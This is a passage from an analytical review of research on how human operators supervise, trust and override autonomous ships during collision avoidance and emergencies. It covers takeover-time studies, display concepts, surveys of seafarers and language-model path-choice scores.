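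The experts also had an advantage, because the method gives them all the relevant information and suggests letting them replay the encounter. An officer with a minute or two has to guess what the other ships will do, and people are not especially good at this. After ten minutes of study, the Swedish navigators predicted another ship's manoeuvre correctly or nearly so in 67 of 109 cases. Some of the decisions judged wrong in Storfjorden may have been sensible given what the officer could know at the time.

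The score also leaves out what the officer does after intervening. An officer who rightly stops a bad detour but then steers into danger gets the same credit as one who then steers safely. When experts disagree about a manoeuvre, it might be more informative to have them compare the officer's manoeuvre with the ship's proposal, without knowing which is which.

*A Remote Operator's Ship Collision Avoidance Performance Evaluation Model* (2025) compares trainee remote operators in a simulator with an AI collision-avoidance system in equivalent situations, and proposes using the comparison to evaluate the operators. The trainees' decisions diverged from the system's. The comparison may be useful for teaching people to steer from ashore, since it does not depend on an instructor's opinion. But it would be unsuitable for testing supervision, because a trainee who always agreed with the system would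 get full marks even when the system was wrong, and one who correctly rejected its decision would be marked down.

### What moves trust while the ship manoeuvres

The Storfjorden results cannot show whether officers intervened out of distrust or because they misread the traffic. *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) measured trust directly. The 26 participants were experienced seafarers, including captains, officers and pilots, and half had more than eight years at sea. They watched a simulated autonomous ship avoid a collision but could not intervene.

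The ship was a 225-metre bulk carrier heading east. A container ship approached from its starboard side, so the bulk carrier had to give way. It turned to starboard early, at the usual time or at the last feasible moment, or it turned to port at the usual time. The port turn broke the COLREGs, but all four manoeuvres avoided a collision. Participants believed they were watching an autonomous system, while an experienced ship operator secretly steered the vessel according to a script.

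After each run, participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale for five stages: at the start, during ordinary sailing, when the ship decided on its manoeuvre, while it carried it out, and at the end. Song and colleagues analysed the ratings with a linear mixed model, a form of regression for repeated measurements of the same people. In simplified form, the trust that person $i$ reports at stage $j$ of manoeuvre $k$ is

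$$\text{trust}_{ijk} = \mu + \text{stage}_j + \text{manoeuvre}_k + \text{background}_i + u_i + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline, $\varepsilon$ is unexplained variation, and $u_i$ is how much more or less trusting person $i$ is in general than their age, experience, rank and type of ship would predict. The full model also lets the effect of the stage vary with the manoeuvre and people's backgrounds.

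Stage, manoeuvre and background explained about 34% of the variation in trust, and adding $u_i$ raised this to 77%. Much of the variation therefore depended on who gave the rating, which fits the contrast in Storfjorden between the officer who intervened seven times and the one who intervened twice.

Trust was lower when the ship decided on its manoeuvre and while it carried it out than in the two earlier stages, and it partly recovered at the end. The average ratings for the five stages ranged only from 3.62 to 3.94, a gap of about a fifth of the typical spread between ratings, although Song and colleagues describe the fall as sharp. If a fall in trust makes people more willing to intervene, under a veto arrangement it does so when their chance to object is about to expire.

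The direction of the turn had a clearer effect. Participants trusted the ship more after the usual starboard turn than after the port turn. They were right to do so, even though the port turn succeeded. Early and last-moment turns also received lower ratings than a turn at the usual time, which the researchers take as support for their hypothesis about timing. However, the only significant difference they report between individual manoeuvres is between the starboard and port turns.

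People gave all five stage ratings after the run, so what the ship did later influenced how they remembered their "initial" trust. The results are consistent with this problem. The manoeuvre affected trust overall, but its effect did not differ significantly between stages, although the ship behaved identically in the first two. To find out how trust changes during a manoeuvre, researchers would have to ask people while it is happening, or infer it from behaviour such as how often they check the radar.

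The findings about participants' backgrounds are weaker still. Those with less than five years at sea reported high and steady trust, while those with more than eight years reported lower trust that fell slightly, but the first group had only five people. Trust fell more among the under-30s than among older participants, but the youngest participant was 29. Song and colleagues also list 20 people in each of two groups, which does not fit the total of 26 participants.

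After each run, participants answered five further questions about whether the ship was dependable, predictable and like a trained human operator, whether it could handle future encounters, and how unsafe they had felt. Answers to the first four were correlated, and Song and colleagues call what they share "system competence". It correlated moderately with trust at every stage. Answers to the safety question did not follow this pattern and were linked only to initial trust. The researchers suggest that people took safety for granted in a simulator. The wording may also have contributed, because this was the only question on which a high score was unfavourable to the ship.

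Song and colleagues also built a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one thing depends on others. In this network, trust at each stage depends on trust at the stage before and, when the ship decides, also on the direction and timing of the turn. For the stage when the ship is turning, the network gives a 33% chance of low trust if the turn is to port. A starboard turn at the usual time gives the highest chance of high trust, at 28%. The researchers fitted the network to the same participants' ratings, so it summarises the experiment's results without independently confirming them.

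Participants could not reject any of the ship's decisions, so these results don't show whether trust affects rejection. Researchers could test this by running the Storfjorden encounters and asking officers, just before each detour begins, how much they trust the ship.

### From traffic to smoke

In a traffic encounter, a supervisor can check the ship's actions against the COLREGs, and the seafarers who watched the bulk carrier rated it lower when it broke them. The rules are much less useful for judging the ship's actions when the emergency involves a burning boat.

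The Swedish navigators also had their own plan before they judged the software's, and they used the advice mainly to check that plan. An operator who learns of the smoke after the ferry has begun to turn has no plan to compare. They may accept the turn for lack of an alternative, or take control out of unease, as some of the Storfjorden officers perhaps did. The traffic experiments do not show which is more likely.

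The Storfjorden method could test whether supervisors reject the right manoeuvres. The fire scenes of Christensen and colleagues already have ratings of which paths are acceptable, so researchers could script a ship to follow an acceptable path in most scenes and a clearly unacceptable one in a few. Operators could approve the manoeuvre early, let it proceed or stop it. Most runs should contain no hazard, so that operators do not expect one.

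## Experiments on takeover time and supervising several ships

In Storfjorden, an officer who stopped a bad detour too late got the same mark as one who never stopped it. That is reasonable, because a rejection helps only while another manoeuvre can still work. Ships take time to turn or stop, so that chance ends before the ship reaches the hazard.

### How long an operator has

An operator who rejects a manoeuvre must notice the alert, understand the scene and decide what to do instead. The ship must then respond to the helm. If $T$ is the time between the alert and the moment the ship would reach the hazard, the rejection works only if

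$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{ship}} < T$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a cargo ship doing 10 knots wrongly keeps its course towards an anchored barge. The alert sounds 600 metres from the barge, and the ship needs 350 metres to turn clear. The operator therefore has 250 metres, or about 49 seconds, in which to start the turn. An operator who takes 20 seconds to notice, understand and decide uses 103 metres and can still turn clear. One who takes 60 seconds uses 309 metres and is too late, although the barge is still 291 metres ahead and the chart shows open water in between.

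How long the ship takes to respond depends partly on what it is already doing. If it has begun to turn the wrong way, the operator has to stop that turn before turning back, so vetoing a turn before it starts takes less time than overriding it halfway through.

Lee and Youn (2025), in *Key Steering Characteristics for Training Remote Operators of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, compared how expert and novice navigators steer to avoid a collision. The experts moved the rudder earlier and changed heading more smoothly, while the novices reacted late and their heading changes varied more. Some of the novices' delay may have come from slow decisions, because rudder timing includes both the time taken to decide and the time taken to steer.

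Operators can start one stage before finishing the previous one. For example, they can slow the ship as soon as the alert sounds, which lengthens $T$, and then assess the situation. A fallback manoeuvre can also lengthen $T$ before the operator responds.

### Seconds in experiments, minutes in a survey

In 2024 Shyshova and colleagues published their first experimental results on takeovers of highly automated inland vessels. According to Christensen and colleagues' summary, a takeover is likely to last more than 20 seconds even in a simplified scenario. For planning, 20 seconds is closer to a minimum than an average, because a second vessel nearby or rain on the camera lens would probably lengthen the takeover.

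Captains of merchant ships give much longer times. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) surveyed 47 master mariners, who are licensed to command ships, about times when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. For a captain resting in a cabin, such a call is much like a request to take over from a ship that has been sailing itself. On average, the captains said they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The longest answers were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

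The most common reasons for an emergency call were a threat of collision (44%), technical failure (25%), heavy traffic (21%) and bad weather (14%). Captains mentioned fire only when asked about their most stressful call. The researchers suggest that captains do not think of fire as something they normally have to handle. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how long a captain needs to make sense of a fire.

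The survey and the inland experiments differ in several ways:

- **The walk.** Captains had to get to the bridge, and their answers do not separate the walk from the time they spent understanding the situation. Operators ashore would usually sit close to their controls.
- **What people knew beforehand.** A captain often arrives without knowing why the officer called or how urgent it is. People who take part in a takeover experiment are likely to expect a takeover.
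- **The scene.** The captains described real ships and real weather, while the 20-second figure applies even to simplified scenarios.
- **The method.** The captains estimated their times from memory, which, as Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge, can mislead.

The walk alone may not explain the gap. If it took two of the 2.9 minutes, the captains would still have spent 54 seconds working out what was happening, well over twice the figure from the inland vessels.

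The captains' times fit quite well with one design, described by Wróbel and colleagues, in which a small crew stays on board, does not watch the ship constantly, and comes when the system calls. Engineers on many ships already work like this, resting in their cabins while an alarm system monitors the engine room. An operator ashore who is watching the right screen should be much faster.

Opinions differ on how quickly an operator can take over. Rødseth and Wennersberg think that an operator ashore very likely needs less than a minute. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, asks whether designers should plan for "six seconds or six minutes" and answers that it depends on how complex the situation is and what the operator was doing before. An officer already following the situation from the bridge may be ready within seconds. Porathe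 thinks an operator who has been busy with another vessel is more likely to need minutes. The table shows how far a ship travels during each of these takeover times.

| Ship's speed | 20 seconds | 60 seconds | 2.9 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4 knots** | 41 m | 123 m | 358 m |
| **10 knots** | 103 m | 309 m | 895 m |
| **18 knots** | 185 m | 556 m | 1,611 m |

If another ship is approaching head-on at the same speed, the gap between them closes by twice these distances. Nine of the 47 captains said they needed five minutes in an emergency, and eight of them had last served on container ships, which are fast. Wróbel and colleagues calculate that a ship travelling at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles, or almost 2.8 kilometres, in that time.

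The captains nevertheless reported having enough time on average. In their most stressful calls they needed 3.1 minutes and had 8.1, which left five minutes for deciding and for the ship to respond. But a human officer had chosen when to call them and could keep steering until they arrived. Software that raises the alarm late, or can't handle the situation while it waits, would leave a captain less time. Some calls may also have left almost no time, since 8.1 minutes is an average.

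### One operator and three ships

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these conditions in a simulator with 32 gamers and navigators. Participants supervised either one vessel or three, with or without a decision support system. They monitored passively for 5 or 30 minutes before a critical event, then had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with it.

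Participants intervened twice. The first time, the automation detected the critical event and handed over control. The second time, participants had to detect the event and take control themselves. The second task is closer to rejecting a ship's decision, because the automation did not prompt them to intervene. But all participants did this task after the handover, so they had already seen the automation reach its limits.

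People performed worse when they supervised three vessels, when they had only 20 seconds to take over, and when they had no decision support. Monitoring time affected how bored they were but made little difference to their performance. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall.

The result for time fits the inland experiments. If a takeover takes more than 20 seconds even in a simple case, people given only 20 seconds will often be late or act before they understand the scene. The experiment tested only 20 and 60 seconds, so it cannot show how performance changes between them, which a designer would need to know to choose between a 30-second and a 45-second warning.

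The finding on boredom is only weakly reassuring, because the longer monitoring period barely reached Bainbridge's limit for sustained attention, about half an hour. An operator partway through a watch of several hours may do worse.

The experiment also does not show that gamers could replace navigators. Five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, the same as the number of participants. If each person worked under one combination, every comparison was between two groups of 16. An experiment of that size reliably detects only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so a smaller advantage for navigators could easily go unnoticed. The participants also faced only events that called for intervention, so they did not have to recognise a sound manoeuvre and leave it alone. The officers in Storfjorden often failed to do this, and knowledge of the COLREGs may matter more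 for that judgement than speed at the controls.

The comparison between one vessel and three matters because an owner saves little from remote operation if every ship needs its own operator. MUNIN, a research project on uncrewed ships that ran from 2013 to 2015, planned for one operator to watch six ships on the open ocean. According to Porathe, the plan was for fewer ships per operator in complex waters and probably only one during mooring. Six ships on an empty sea might be easier to supervise than three in a busy strait, so the results of Veitch and colleagues do not rule this plan out. But Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration that one operator can supervise several vessels robustly and with acceptable performance in realistic conditions.

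Supervising more ships slows the operator's response to alerts, even if the operator never confuses one ship with another. Suppose, as an invented example, that each ship needs the operator's full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. When one ship raises an alert, the chance that the operator is busy with another is about 10% with three ships and 23% with six. If each job takes three minutes and the operator finishes it before turning to the new alert, the average wait in those cases is a minute and a half, during which a ship at 10 knots covers 463 metres. The assumption of independence is optimistic, because ships in the same waters share fog and traffic, and ships on the same network lose their connection together. Their alerts would therefore tend to arrive in clusters.

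The calculation also leaves out the effort of switching between ships. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* lists high switching demands, fatigue from watching many screens and floods of alarms among the difficulties of supervising several vessels. An operator who switches from one ferry to another has to remember where the second was going and why before they can understand a turn it makes.

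Research with more vessels is under way in Japan. *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* (Murai, 2026) describes an experiment in which a captain monitors four vessels while sensors record eye movements and heart activity. The experiment uses replayed navigation data, which cannot respond to commands, so it can show where the captain looks but not whether the captain would turn a ship in time.

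### Porathe's alarm and handover proposals

An uncrewed ship has no junior officer to brief the person taking over, so much of the information an officer would give in a few sentences has to come from the screen. In the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, 27 of 37 captains said the officer's handover had been effective in their most stressful call. Only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms and messages, and 11 called the alarms ineffective.

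Porathe proposes a "quickly getting into the loop" display for this purpose. It appears automatically with an alarm and shows only what the operator needs to understand the situation. In his example, a chime sounds and the screen shows an orange border, which means the operator does not have to act. An icon shows another ship on the port bow, as it would look from the bridge, and indicates that the other ship should give way. A short text can give the system's interpretation of the situation and its planned action, including the COLREGs rule it is applying. The screen also shows the weather, because a separate rule applies in restricted visibility.

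Red pie charts count down to when the ship will carry out its proposed manoeuvre, which in the example is a round turn to starboard. The operator can veto the manoeuvre until then. An operator who sees that 50 seconds remain can spend 30 of them checking the camera.

The countdown could mislead, however, because it runs to the ship's own action. The operator's last chance to correct the ship may come later, or earlier if the operator's preferred manoeuvre needs more room than the ship's. In the barge example, if the ship was set to stop 60 seconds after the alert, the countdown would still show 11 seconds when it became too late to turn. A second countdown to that point would help, although the software would have to identify which alternative the operator had in mind.

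Porathe also wants the display to offer alternative routes that the operator could click on and the automation would follow. Dashed lines would show what other vessels might do. An operator who learns a vessel's intentions by radio could click on the matching line, and the automation would plan around it. Deciding and steering would both take less time, since the operator would reject one manoeuvre by choosing another. If the alternatives on the screen are safe, a correct rejection would also be less likely to lead to a bad manoeuvre.

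Porathe's main rule for handovers is that the automation must never pass the ship to an unprepared operator. He suggests assigning operators a readiness level according to how many ships they are watching and where. The ship's automation could then estimate roughly how long its operator needs and adapt its behaviour. If the operator needed three minutes, it would have to request help at least three minutes ahead or deal with the problem itself. Managers could also mix demanding and quiet periods over a shift.

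The designers of the Storfjorden experiment recognised that asking the operator to take over earlier would bring more false alarms. Warning in stages may ease this trade-off. *Three-Stage Predictive Warning System for Human Takeover in Automated Inland Vessels* (2024) proposes three stages, and an early one could prompt the operator to look before asking for a decision.

Porathe doubts that operators who have lost their ship-handling skills could steer entirely by hand. He would rather let them set a heading and speed or drag points on the planned route. For emergencies he suggests a joystick with a button on top that takes control from the automation. Operators who can no longer handle the ship gain little from a right to override it at all times, but simpler controls might make that right more useful.

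Lost communications need a different remedy, because no display can help an operator who receives no data. *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, another concept paper from Norway, suggests running a copy of the ship's AI in the control centre, so that the operator could follow the ship's predicted actions during a short break in the connection. These predictions would be least reliable if something unexpected happened to the ship during the break.

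Porathe's 2023 paper sets out these proposals as concepts and reports no tests of them. The year before, Porathe (2022), in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, had presented the display as an early concept from unfinished work. Other studies have tried related ideas:

- **Decision support.** Veitch and colleagues found that people did better with a decision support system than without one. That favours giving operators help of this kind, but it does not show that Porathe's display would provide it.
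- **A period for objecting.** The Storfjorden officers had one, but the researchers did not compare it with a shorter period or with none.

A test of the display itself would have to measure accuracy as well as speed. Porathe concedes that the display works only if the automation has interpreted the situation correctly, which will not always be possible. If the software mistakes a swimmer for a buoy, the screen will show a buoy and a sensible plan for passing it, and an operator who trusts the screen may accept the plan within seconds.

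## Ratings and surveys of acceptable emergency actions

An operator is right to stop a manoeuvre only if it is unsafe, so someone has to judge which manoeuvres are unsafe. The COLREGs give little guidance on fires and people in the water, so researchers have asked people for their judgments. Christensen and colleagues asked raters to mark acceptable actions on pictures of a harbour. Other researchers have asked seafarers what they think of automated advice. Neither the raters nor the seafarers were supervising a moving ship that they could stop.

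### How raters decided what was acceptable

The 40 pictures came from the forward camera of the five-metre research vessel in a sheltered harbour. Ten show a fire, ten a person in the water, ten the flag that warns of divers, and ten a sign, such as one marking a restricted area. The people and flags were real, but an image generator added the fires and signs.

Raters saw the same numbered paths as the model. They marked every path they found acceptable and picked one as best, and they could also choose to hold position. Christensen and colleagues counted an option as acceptable if at least 60% of the scene's raters had marked it. Every scene had at least 11 raters, and with 11, an option needed seven votes.

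Without such a threshold, one very cautious rater could rule out every path. But with so few raters, a single vote can decide whether a path passes. If exactly half of all possible raters would accept a path, it still has a 27% chance of getting at least seven of the 11 votes. If 70% would accept it, it has a 21% chance of falling short. Some choices counted as unacceptable were probably ones most people would have allowed.

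A rater who found no action acceptable was counted as choosing to hold position. That is a reasonable way to score a system that has to do something, but it hides the judgment that every option is bad, which matters to an operator. It may also make holding position look more popular than it was.

Christensen and colleagues do not say who the raters were. Mariners, engineers and students might answer differently. A mariner who sees a person in the water may think about how to recover them and whether the thrusters could injure them, while someone who has never handled a boat may just want the vessel to keep away.

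The raters also did not see which path the model had chosen. This kept their judgement independent, but they never accepted or rejected a decision by the ship. An operator who finds the ferry already turning might let it follow a path they would not have marked as acceptable beforehand.

### How the model's choices compared with simple rules

In December 2025, Christensen and colleagues published their scores for 21 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5 set to low reasoning effort, chose an acceptable action in 27 of the 40 scenes (68%, 95% confidence interval 52% to 80%). They tested models available that year, so newer models may do better.

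The researchers compared the models with simple rules that don't depend on what the picture means. Always taking the path furthest to starboard was acceptable in 50% of scenes (interval 35–65%), and always holding position was acceptable in 45% (31–60%). The table shows how many scenes each response got right, out of ten scenes of each kind.

| Response | Fire | Person overboard | Diver flag | Sign | All 40 scenes |
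|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5, low effort** | 8 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 27 (68%) |
| **Furthest to starboard** | 5 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 20 (50%) |
| **Hold position** | 6 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 18 (45%) |
| **Keep present course** | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 (13%) |

The model's interval overlaps with those of the starboard rule and of holding position. This overlap does not rule out a real difference, because every method faced the same 40 scenes and a scene-by-scene comparison is more sensitive. The table implies that only the model's choice was acceptable in at least ten scenes, and only the starboard rule's in at least three. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as ten to three would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Any further scenes on which they differed would weaken the evidence. The evidence that the model beats holding position is stronger, but it also depends on how many scenes those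 two methods differed on.

The 68% is also the highest of 21 noisy scores, so it is probably partly luck. The same model scored between 55% and 60% at its three other reasoning settings. The researchers also asked each model three times per scene and used the majority choice, whereas the software on the vessel asks only once.

The model's entire lead over the starboard rule came from scenes with fires and signs, which an image generator had edited. In those 20 scenes, the model made an acceptable choice in 16 and the starboard rule in six. For people overboard and diver flags, the starboard rule did slightly better, with 14 acceptable choices to the model's 11. Christensen and colleagues accept that edited hazards may be easier to spot, but think the model did worse on flags and distant swimmers mainly because they are small and rare.

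The starboard rule does not use the picture, so its success cannot come from recognising diver flags and probably reflects where the hazards happened to lie. In the 20 scenes with people or flags, raters placed the starboard path among the best options only once, compared with six times for the model's choice.

Keeping the present course was acceptable in just five scenes, so if an operator rejected a manoeuvre and let the ferry carry on as before, that would usually be wrong too. Holding position was acceptable in seven of the ten sign scenes but only one of the ten diver-flag scenes. The research vessel holds position if the model fails to respond, so near divers its fallback would usually be an action the raters did not accept.

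An operator who agreed with the raters would want to stop the best model's choice in 13 of 40 scenes, or about a third. In the earlier signal detection example, only 5% of manoeuvres were unsafe. If the operator again rejected 80% of the bad choices and 20% of the good ones, about two in three rejections would be right, compared with about one in six in that example. An unacceptable path is not always dangerous, because the software had already removed paths that came too close to anything other than water. Even so, an operator has much more reason to doubt the ship near a diver flag than during an ordinary crossing.

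### Signs that could mislead an operator

An operator may judge the ship by its explanation. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, described the scenes nearly as well, on average, as the best models, but its choices were acceptable in 45% of scenes. Its scores for each hazard are identical to those for holding position, so it probably held position almost every time. Models were instructed to prefer this when uncertain, and it is often sensible. GPT-4.1 recognised the hazard in all ten fire scenes, but its choice fell short of the raters' consensus in four of them. An operator who read its accurate account would have little reason to suspect this.

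The ship's first movements can also mislead operators. All the paths lead forward from the bow, so the ship may have to move slightly closer to a hazard before it passes it. In the simulated fire scenes, the ship was on average 0.3 metres closer to the fire after ten seconds and only 1.1 metres further away after 30. An operator who watches only the first ten seconds could easily conclude that the ship is heading for the fire and reject a path that would have increased the distance.

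False alerts could wear down the operator's attention before any of this happens. Christensen and colleagues tested their monitor on pictures from another ship-camera collection. It flagged all ten pictures with artificial hazards, such as a burning dock, but also about 4% of 100 ordinary ones. Since it checks a picture every one or two seconds, a 4% error rate would produce one or two false flags a minute. Successive pictures of the same harbour look much alike, so the false flags would probably come in bursts. The operator would need some further filter before a flag became an alarm.

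### Five people take over the research vessel

Christensen and colleagues used a slower setting of GPT-5 for the five runs on the water because it had described diver flags well. But in the still pictures, it had chosen an acceptable action in only five of the ten diver-flag scenes.

The five participants all had ties to the project. Three had never driven a boat, and the other two had never steered one remotely. Each imagined being a captain ashore in charge of ten ferries. They did not know what the hazard would be, but the researchers had told them they would need to take control and bring the vessel to the nearest dock. The researchers' example of thinking aloud also ended with someone deciding to take over.

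All five did so safely, and all recognised the hazard to some extent. Their takeovers do not count as rejections, because the instructions gave them no option to let the manoeuvre continue. According to the protocol, participants came to the controls only after the model had chosen a path and the vessel had started to move, so they did not have to decide what to do during the about 30 seconds the model took to respond. Making that decision would be one of the hardest parts of a real emergency.

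The participants' comments are more useful. Several did not know whether the automation was steering or only suggesting a path, or when it had tried to turn away from the flag. Under a standing override, an operator with this confusion can accept a manoeuvre by accident, because someone who believes the ship needs permission to act will see no urgency in refusing while the ship carries out the manoeuvre.

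The controls had two screens, with the camera view and the model's explanation on the upper one and a map on the lower one. People who watched the camera missed the predicted path and the time since detection, both of which were on the map. Those who watched the map paid less attention to what was happening on the water. Participants asked for the following in the camera view itself:

- a label on the hazard, with its distance and bearing
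- the vessel's own path and a recommended safe corridor
- continuous tracking, so that a hazard would not seem to disappear between pictures.

They also wanted shorter text. The instructions limited the model to 15 words for each of three parts, but people trying to steer still found the text too long, and some ignored it. Ignoring an explanation reduces the danger if it is misleading, but loses the benefit if it is correct.

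Christensen and colleagues concluded from these comments that the display should always show who is in control and announce any change. This seems right even with evidence from only five people, because operators must know a manoeuvre is under way before they can knowingly accept it. The other requests need testing. For example, a safe corridor drawn over the camera picture might help operators check the ship's path, or it might persuade them that they do not need to check it.

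### A survey with an assistant that was always right

In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed people from the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network about an automated collision-avoidance assistant. Of the 166 people who opened the online survey, 66 completed it. About half were captains or officers of the watch, and the others included students. Most of those who quit did so in the first ten minutes, so those who finished may have been unusually interested in the subject.

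Respondents imagined being a captain whose officer had called them to the bridge too late. They looked at still images of an electronic chart and of ship-tracking data, then wrote what they noticed, what worried them and what they would do. Next they saw the same situation with the assistant's decision and scores showing how much speed and rudder had influenced it. Each scenario had four situations. The first scenario was a clear encounter, and the second was ambiguous, with four more vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by.

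After each scenario, respondents rated their trust on a five-point scale. They tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive or suspicious, but were neutral about more positive statements. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two scenarios (p = 0.94).

The results don't rule out an effect of ambiguous traffic on trust, because everyone saw the ambiguous scenario second, after the assistant had already been right four times. The harder traffic may have lowered trust while the assistant's good record raised it. To separate the two effects, half of the respondents would have to see the ambiguous scenario first. Jirak and colleagues also suggest that still images may have been too unrealistic to engage people, who were unlikely to worry much about a fishing boat that didn't move.

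Respondents mostly disagreed that they had changed their plans after seeing the assistant. The median rating was 2 out of 5, with slightly more agreement in the ambiguous scenario. Respondents' own plans generally matched the answers the researchers expected, and the assistant always gave the correct decision, so they usually had no reason to change. The low ratings therefore do not necessarily show healthy independence from the assistant.

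The survey also cannot be used to tell whether a captain had worked out the traffic situation or would have agreed with anything the assistant proposed. These two kinds of captain would answer differently only if the assistant recommended a bad manoeuvre, such as turning towards the fishing boat, and it never did.

The survey could in principle reveal wrong rejections, in which someone sticks to a bad plan despite good advice, but not wrong acceptances or right rejections, because both require an unsafe recommendation and the assistant gave none. Everything respondents had seen justified high trust in the assistant, so the ratings cannot show whether their trust would fall when it should. Jirak and colleagues sensibly recommend that designers aim for calibrated trust, but testing for it would require an assistant that is sometimes wrong.

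In one or two of the eight situations, the researchers could have had the assistant overlook a vessel or recommend a turn to the wrong side, with the same layout and the same confident scores. They could then have counted how many people who had first planned a safe action switched to the unsafe one. They would have needed to tell respondents about the deception afterwards, which is routine in psychology.

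One survey statement directly concerned rejection: "If my own view differed, I would override the assistant." People who agreed with it more strongly tended to rate the assistant less favourably on other questions. This would be expected if distrust encourages rejection, but it only links one opinion with another. It does not show whether these people would notice a wrong recommendation and form a different view in time.

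In their written comments, respondents anticipated situations in which the assistant would be wrong, such as failed sensors, false satellite positions and encounters that develop step by step. They recognised that people can accept bad advice, though they often described this as a problem for younger officers. Several worried that junior officers would rely on the assistant too much and never learn to judge traffic themselves. One wrote that the officer "would stop thinking by himself".

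### What seafarers say about emergencies

Surveys of attitudes cover more people and a wider range of emergencies, but their questions are less specific. *1,009 Ship Officers Explain Why They Do Not Trust Autonomous Vessels*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), reports that the Norwegian officers surveyed were broadly sceptical about the safety of autonomous ships. Their greatest worries included emergency handling, the erosion of skills and the loss of human judgement.

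The raters of the harbour pictures judged only the path, but some of seafarers' concerns have little to do with steering. *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) lists 12 concerns and needs, including the need for a human override, with comments from seafarers. One asks, "Who will evacuate passengers?" An operator ashore could fully agree with the ferry's turn away from a fire and still consider its handling of the emergency unacceptable, because nobody is on board to calm the passengers or help them into life jackets.

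Someone's general support for having an override also does not show when they would use it. Two officers may both insist on being able to take control, but one may do so at every alert while the other waits until a collision is close. In Storfjorden, the officers who intervened most and least often might well have given the same survey answer.

No published survey appears to have had working operators accept or reject a ship's response to a fire or a person overboard. Christensen and colleagues used realistic hazards, but their raters were unidentified and did not see the ship's decision. Jirak and colleagues showed decisions to many experienced seafarers, but those decisions were always correct and concerned ordinary traffic.

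### When answers and actions differ

Even a survey that asked the right question might not predict what operators do. The Storfjorden officers who took control only to start a good manoeuvre sooner would have rated that manoeuvre acceptable in a survey.

The opposite can happen when time runs out. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 operators see a picture of a ferry's planned turn past a burning boat. Given as long as they like, 80 say they would reject it and 20 say they would accept it. On the water they have 20 seconds, and only half of each group decides in time. The outcome then depends on the arrangement:

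| | Turn goes ahead | Turn does not go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Unhurried survey** | 20 | 80 |
| **Veto, 20 seconds to object** | 60 | 40 |
| **Approval needed within 20 seconds** | 10 | 90 |

No operator in this example changes their mind, but under a veto arrangement the turn goes ahead three times as often as the operators would like, because the ship counts the 50 who are still thinking as having agreed. The survey results badly overestimate how well these operators protect the ferry if the turn is dangerous, but if it is safe, their slowness has prevented many wrong rejections.

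Time pressure may also change what people think, because it limits what they can find out. Someone answering a survey might plan to check the camera, call the burning boat by radio and then decide. With 20 seconds, they may have time only to check the camera. People may not predict this well, and nobody timed the captains who gave Wróbel and colleagues their estimates.

People may also misjudge how much automated advice affects them. Jirak and colleagues' respondents said they had seldom changed their plans. In the Swedish simulator experiment, the advice probably influenced the navigators in 11 of the 29 cases the researchers classified. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the Swedish navigators sailed moving ships and received updated suggestions. But a navigator who followed advice to turn two minutes earlier than planned might honestly report that the plan had not changed.

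To measure the gap between survey ratings and decisions under pressure, the same operators would have to judge the same manoeuvres twice, once from pictures without a time limit and once in a simulator with the ship already moving. Half should start with the simulator, and some of the manoeuvres should be clearly bad. If operators under pressure allow more of both the good and the bad manoeuvres, they have either become more willing to accept them or run out of time to intervene. Recording what they looked at and questioning them straight after each run would help distinguish these explanations. If they stop more good manoeuvres and allow more bad ones, the pressure has made it harder to tell them apart, and a longer warning or a better view would probably help more than advice to trust the ship less.

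## Studies of the information operators need to judge a manoeuvre

An operator with 20 seconds to judge a ferry's turn can take in only a few facts, so designers must choose which to show. The table lists seven questions those facts should answer, with invented examples involving the ferry, the smoking boat and a swimmer.

| Question | What the screen might show | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
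| **What has the ship detected?** | A box around the moored boat, but none around the swimmer | Assuming that the ferry has detected the swimmer |
| **How sure is it?** | "Smoke or exhaust: uncertain" | Treating a guess as a sighting |
| **What will it do?** | The planned path for the next minute | Stopping a good turn because it starts towards the smoke |
| **Why?** | "Keeping clear of smoke" | Taking the turn for a steering fault |
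| **What else could it do?** | Two other clear paths and a stop button | Replacing the turn with something worse |
| **How long remains?** | 25 seconds until it is too late to turn | Checking for too long |
| **Who is in control?** | "Ferry steering" | Thinking that the ferry is waiting for permission |

Most research on these questions concerns collision avoidance. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes a study of what a supervisor needs to know, based on the COLREGs and on interviewing and observing 11 navigators. Slides by van de Merwe (2023) show that the researchers also used written procedures and case studies, and checked the results in workshops with experts. They concluded that supervisors need to see how the system processes information as well as what it decides.

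In *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023) instead showed participants little more than the ship's suggested manoeuvre. They asked seven final-year deck-officer students, each with at least two years' experience at sea, to imagine looking after eight ships from a remote operations centre. As in the Storfjorden experiment, the students could let the ship follow its suggested route or choose another manoeuvre. None of the suggestions would have caused a collision, but in four of the eight scenarios a better manoeuvre was available.

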